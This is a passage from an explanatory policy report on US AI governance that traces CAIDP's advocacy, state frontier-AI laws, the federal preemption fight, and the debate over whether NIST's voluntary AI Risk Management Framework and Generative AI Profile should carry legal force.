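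The Trump administration replaced both memoranda in April 2025. For what it called "high-impact" AI, OMB kept the requirements for impact assessments, testing before use, monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, and gave agencies a year to comply. It dropped the separate duty to identify and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The other duties survived the revocation of Biden's order partly because the 2020 Act, on which CAIDP had based its demand, still required OMB to guide agencies.

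### State laws for the largest developers

States have since imposed duties on private companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. A first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), and the state has already opened registration.

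Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to what CAIDP asked for. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) described it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, and most of it takes effect at the start of 2027. The audits begin in 2028, a delay similar to the one NTIA suggested, which gives auditors and developers some time to prepare.

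These laws legally require disclosure, and Illinois also requires audits, but they are much narrower than CAIDP's demands. California's law mainly covers catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. A small company that sells hiring software falls outside all three laws, however badly its product treats applicants.

A 2021 New York City law requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using an automated hiring tool and to notify applicants. The law predates CAIDP's comments to NTIA, so they cannot have caused it. The audits compare how a tool treats applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, so they could easily miss the nurse's misread license.

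### The fight over preemption

Congress can preempt state AI laws by passing a federal law that overrides them. In May 2025, House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws to a budget bill. On May 13, CAIDP urged the National Association of Attorneys General to oppose preemption. Preemption would have been especially damaging to CAIDP's aims because there was no comprehensive federal AI law to replace state protections.

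Three days later, 40 attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose the ban. They enforce state laws, so they had their own reasons to object, and they had probably begun preparing a letter with that many signatures before CAIDP wrote. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on July 1, 2025.

In December 2025, President Trump turned to an executive order, which told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, so the administration still needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to override them. In November 2026, California's law remained in force and New York was preparing to enforce its own.

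## What CAIDP told NIST, and what NIST's voluntary guidance contains

There is no good evidence that CAIDP helped shape NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which NIST spent eighteen months writing and opened to public comment several times. NIST's *Comments Received for RFI on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, the list for the opening request in July 2021, has 106 entries, including EPIC but not CAIDP. CAIDP is also missing from NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework*. Aleksander Mądry, who later testified alongside Hickok, commented on the first draft, and EPIC and the American Civil Liberties Union commented on the second.

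CAIDP could have contributed in some other way, because NIST (2021) took emailed feedback on a concept paper until January 25, 2022, and held public workshops. But CAIDP's own list of statements includes nothing about the framework.

NIST's list of responses to its request about Executive Order 14110 includes one from CAIDP, dated February 2, 2024, the day of the deadline. The list gives only the name and date, and CAIDP's own list omits the response, so its content is unconfirmed. CAIDP asked for binding duties in other filings, but that does not establish that it did so in this one.

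The request raised several topics that CAIDP could address. NIST (2023) wanted help with a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It asked about human rights impact assessments, methods for auditing AI, checks before an application reaches the public, and documentation that helps people challenge a result or get redress. It also asked about labels for AI-generated content and about red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. NIST preferred "specific and actionable" information to general statements. It wanted to know which methods worked and what they cost, but it did not ask whether companies should have to use them.

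NIST published a draft of the companion on April 29, 2024. EPIC commented on it, but CAIDP is not on NIST's list of commenters.

### Hickok's letters to the advisory committee

More is known about what CAIDP told the National AI Advisory Committee, which uses NIST's address but advises the President. Hickok signed two letters to the committee, so the positions in them are hers as well as CAIDP's.

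The earlier letter (CAIDP, 2022) is dated October 4, 2022, the week the White House released its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Hickok signed it as CAIDP's chair. CAIDP wanted new laws to enforce the Blueprint and a ban on federal purchases of technology that did not comply with it. It also wanted the developers and users of automated systems to report impact assessments. Each report would specify who performed the assessment, who evaluated the system and how the organization would correct any problems. Companies would have to allow independent evaluations for discrimination, and evaluations of government systems would be public.

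These details fill some of the gaps in the six points CAIDP later sent to NTIA. But a duty to let outsiders evaluate a system is weaker than a duty to commission an audit. If no university or advocacy group has the time and money to examine a hospital's hiring tool, the hospital can comply without anyone checking the tool.

In the letter of March 3, 2023, CAIDP asked the committee to include five recommendations in its report to the President:

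1. Pass laws that promote algorithmic transparency and limit algorithmic bias.
2. Put the Blueprint into effect.
3. Implement the OECD AI Principles.
4. Get OMB to move forward with its overdue rules for federal agencies.
5. Adopt the proposals in CAIDP's *AI and Democratic Values*, which include ending facial recognition for mass surveillance and agreeing a binding AI treaty.

NIST had published the AI RMF five weeks earlier, but CAIDP did not mention it. In its first annual report that May, the committee recommended that the government support public and private adoption of the framework.

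In the letter, CAIDP also wrote that a "focus on technical standards is far too narrow", referring to the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum where the two governments coordinated policy. CAIDP wanted them to agree on legal and regulatory values too. The same reasoning could apply to NIST's work, and Hickok made a similar complaint about US policy to Congress five days later, but neither remark was an assessment of the AI RMF.

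CAIDP was blunter about the committee's own conduct, accusing it of not complying with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which sets rules for openness, and of hiring a private contractor to write its recommendations. It also complained that the committee lacked the subcommittee on AI and law enforcement that Congress had required. In October CAIDP had objected to getting only one week to comment before a meeting, and it now wanted the committee to publish its draft recommendations for comment.

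CAIDP cited a federal task force on AI research as a model. The task force had published an interim report, taken comments for five weeks and held a public listening session. It received 24 responses, but the possibility that few people will comment is not a reason to deny them the chance.

### How the AI Risk Management Framework works

Congress told NIST to develop the framework in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. NIST designed it for organizations of any size, in any industry, and broke the work into four functions. The hospital from the earlier example, which bought a tool to score nurses' job applications, could use them as follows:

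- **Govern:** The hospital decides who is responsible for the tool, trains them and sets rules for buying software. This function applies throughout the other three.
- **Map:** It writes down what the tool is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Someone might notice here that nurses from other states have licenses in different formats.
- **Measure:** It tests the tool for accuracy, bias, security and other qualities, ideally with applications like the ones it actually receives.
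- **Manage:** It decides whether to use the tool, fixes the most serious problems, and monitors the results so that it can switch the tool off if necessary.

NIST divides the four functions into 72 more specific outcomes, such as having a process for safely retiring a system. An organization can choose which ones to pursue.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) does not set an acceptable level of risk, because that level depends on the context and may change over time. Under the framework, organizations should follow any limits that laws or industry rules already set. Where there are none, they should define a "reasonable risk tolerance" for themselves.

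Suppose the hospital finds that the tool misreads 3 in 100 out-of-state licenses, and accepts this error rate because the tool saves recruiters so much time. If it documents the decision and keeps monitoring the errors, it can reasonably say that it follows the framework. But a nurse whose license the tool misread still doesn't get an interview, and CAIDP's argument for legal standards applies directly to this case.

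NIST had good reasons for not setting a universal threshold. It noted that experts had not agreed on reliable ways to measure AI risks, and that organizations can oversimplify or game the measures they do have. Laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use. An AI system is also hard to compare with the person it replaces, since the two may do the job differently. A recruiter might misread more licenses than the tool does, but the hospital can't tell if it never counted the recruiter's errors.

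NIST says in the framework that if severe harm is happening or imminent, development and deployment should stop until the organization can manage the risk. This is the closest NIST comes to CAIDP's demand that companies keep unsafe products off the market, but NIST leaves the decision to the company.

### What the Generative AI Profile adds

On July 26, 2024, NIST released the final Generative AI Profile, the companion on which it had sought advice. The profile applies the framework's four functions to 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including confident-sounding false statements, leaks of private data, and help with making chemical or biological weapons. NIST suggests more than 200 actions in response. *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes these actions as recommendations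 to assist organizations.

Both documents cover much of what CAIDP wanted from NTIA:

| Subject | AI RMF (2023) | Generative AI Profile (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Document the likelihood and size of each expected impact | Assess how generated content might affect different social, economic and cultural groups |
| Independent review | Involve internal experts who did not build the system, outside assessors, or both | Use internal and external evaluations, and keep a model's developers from running certain tests of it |
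| Transparency | Document risks, and tell affected communities about incidents and errors | Record where training data came from, while allowing for trade secrets |
| Redress | Let users and affected communities report problems and appeal results | Set aside time and resources for feedback and recourse |
| Legal duty | None | None |

The row on redress is the most surprising because it covers appeals, which the rejected nurse needs. But NIST does not specify who should hear an appeal, how quickly, or what the hospital must do if she is right. NIST's standard for independent review is also lower than NTIA's, since a colleague from another team can satisfy it.

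Legislatures can give these documents legal effect. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, gives companies a defense if they find their own violations through internal review and substantially comply with the Profile or a similar framework. This encourages companies to adopt NIST's guidance without requiring them to. It also raises EPIC's concern about paperwork that serves mainly to protect companies legally. But the company must have found the violation to use the defense, so written policies alone should not be enough.

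### The dispute over voluntary guidance

The simplest defense of NIST is that it did what Congress asked. NIST explained in its Federal Register notice (2021) that Congress had directed it to work with the private and public sectors on a voluntary framework.

NIST also thought a voluntary framework would work better. It wanted organizations to choose from a catalog of outcomes and methods, because a hospital and a software start-up face different risks and have different resources. It acknowledged that defining trustworthiness in testable ways "remains a work in progress". If Congress had written the best tests of 2021 into law, companies might still have been running them after generative AI made them inadequate.

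Businesses were more willing to accept this kind of guidance. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments*, Richards expressed "serious process concerns" about Executive Order 14110 but appreciation for the AI RMF. Industry support makes companies more likely to use the framework, though they may also like it because it demands so little.

Guidance can adapt quickly, but NIST's record is mixed. NIST finished the Generative AI Profile within nine months of the executive order, much faster than Congress usually passes a major law. That was still 20 months after ChatGPT's release. For the main framework, NIST promised a formal review with outside input by 2028.

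The rights groups' reply is clearest in EPIC's *Feedback of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2022), on the second draft of NIST's framework. EPIC praised NIST for recommending impact assessments and regular tests for accuracy and bias, for telling developers to consult the people their systems affect, and for considering risks to racial equity and the environment. Its main objection was that companies had little incentive to do any of this. Without oversight or possible liability, they could ignore the framework or falsely claim to follow it. EPIC warned that internal checks no outsider saw might be "largely meaningless". CAIDP later made the same objection about incentives to NTIA.

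EPIC wanted NIST to put enforcement actions and penalties in the framework. This was the weakest part of its case, because only Congress could have given NIST that power. EPIC also went too far in suggesting that companies could lie about following the framework "without repercussion". The FTC can act against deceptive claims, so a company that advertised checks it had never made would be taking a legal risk. The bigger problem is proving the lie, because the framework is flexible enough for a company to do very little and still claim to follow it.

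EPIC also asked for guidance specific enough for regulators to use in their own enforcement, with clear examples of acceptable practice. NIST had moved examples out of the draft and into online resources, which it could update more easily. EPIC thought this would hurt small companies most, because they would have to pay consultants to explain what NIST meant.

Specific guidance would also help people who want binding law. A legislature that requires audits needs criteria for them, which NIST has the expertise to write. But "document the likely impacts" is too vague for a regulator to enforce. A requirement to report error rates separately for in-state and out-of-state applicants would be easy to enforce, and would probably have exposed the problem with the nurse's license.

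EPIC also wanted NIST to reject some technologies outright, specifically emotion recognition and software that claims to infer traits such as sexuality from a person's face. It thought no amount of testing could make them acceptable. NIST did not include a list of rejected technologies in the final framework. Careful risk management of such products could even do harm by making a worthless product look respectable.

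Neither side had good evidence about how much the framework changes what companies do. NIST left evaluation of the framework's effectiveness for later. Companies don't have to tell anyone whether they use it, and those that do use it may already have been careful. The case for voluntary guidance is therefore strongest where companies want to manage risks but don't know how, since such guidance does little about companies that find the risks profitable.

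### The framework after January 2025

When the Trump administration asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan in February 2025, CAIDP took part again. Its list of statements dates the submission to March 15, the deadline. Before filing, CAIDP posted ten key points. It wanted the government to:

- encourage AI that needs less energy and data
- ratify the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which the United States had signed in 2024
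- fully fund the AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST that tested advanced models
- keep the Biden administration's rules on buying AI
- define and assign human responsibilities for AI systems
- keep dangerous AI systems out of use, in government and business alike
- do the same for systems that violate privacy, civil liberties or civil rights
- make AI understandable to experts and users
- make its inputs and outputs traceable
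- promote transparency in content moderation and in other systems that affect people's lives

The points on dangerous systems and traceability repeat what CAIDP told NTIA in 2023. But the ten points do not mention mandatory audits, certification or enforceable remedies. They begin with innovation and American leadership, and describe rights as "American values". CAIDP was probably adapting its case to an administration that considered Biden's rules burdensome, though the full submission may have gone further.

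The Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, adopted little of what CAIDP had asked for. The administration had already renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and replaced Biden's purchasing rules. The plan did support research into how AI systems reach their outputs, which fits CAIDP's point about understandable AI. It did not call for ratifying the treaty, and it criticized international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation.

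The plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from the AI RMF. Part of the Govern function concerns DEI among the people who manage AI risks, so NIST would have to rewrite or delete that part. The instruction does not mention impact assessments, testing or appeals, and NIST could leave those intact. It is harder to predict whether NIST will also weaken the sections on harmful bias, because bias and equity are closely related.

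EPIC praised NIST in 2022 for adding racial equity and the environment to the risks it considered. Similar material is now at risk because NIST can change its guidance without a vote in Congress. This lets NIST respond to new technology, but it also lets a new administration change what counts as a risk. The Texas defense refers to the most recent version of the Profile, so rewriting the Profile also changes what companies in Texas have to do to qualify for it.

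The revision has been slow. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a March presentation, listed it among the agency's tasks, along with evaluating Chinese models for censorship and considering a voluntary benchmark for detecting deepfakes. In August 2026, more than a year after the Action Plan, NIST still described the new version as "in progress" and offered the 2023 text.

NIST has also worked on more specialized guidance. According to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), Victoria Pillitteri, who manages a NIST security group, said in May that she expected NIST to release a cybersecurity profile for AI that summer, subject to approval. Her team was also developing security baselines for different kinds of AI, including agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision.

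The argument over voluntary guidance continued in March 2026, when NIST took comments on draft guidance for automated tests of language models. EPIC (2026) and 17 other organizations welcomed consistent methods but wanted civil rights principles to be explicit requirements and tests to be designed for areas such as housing and lending. Better tests would help a regulator show that a lending model discriminates, but a lender could decline to run them unless a law required it to.
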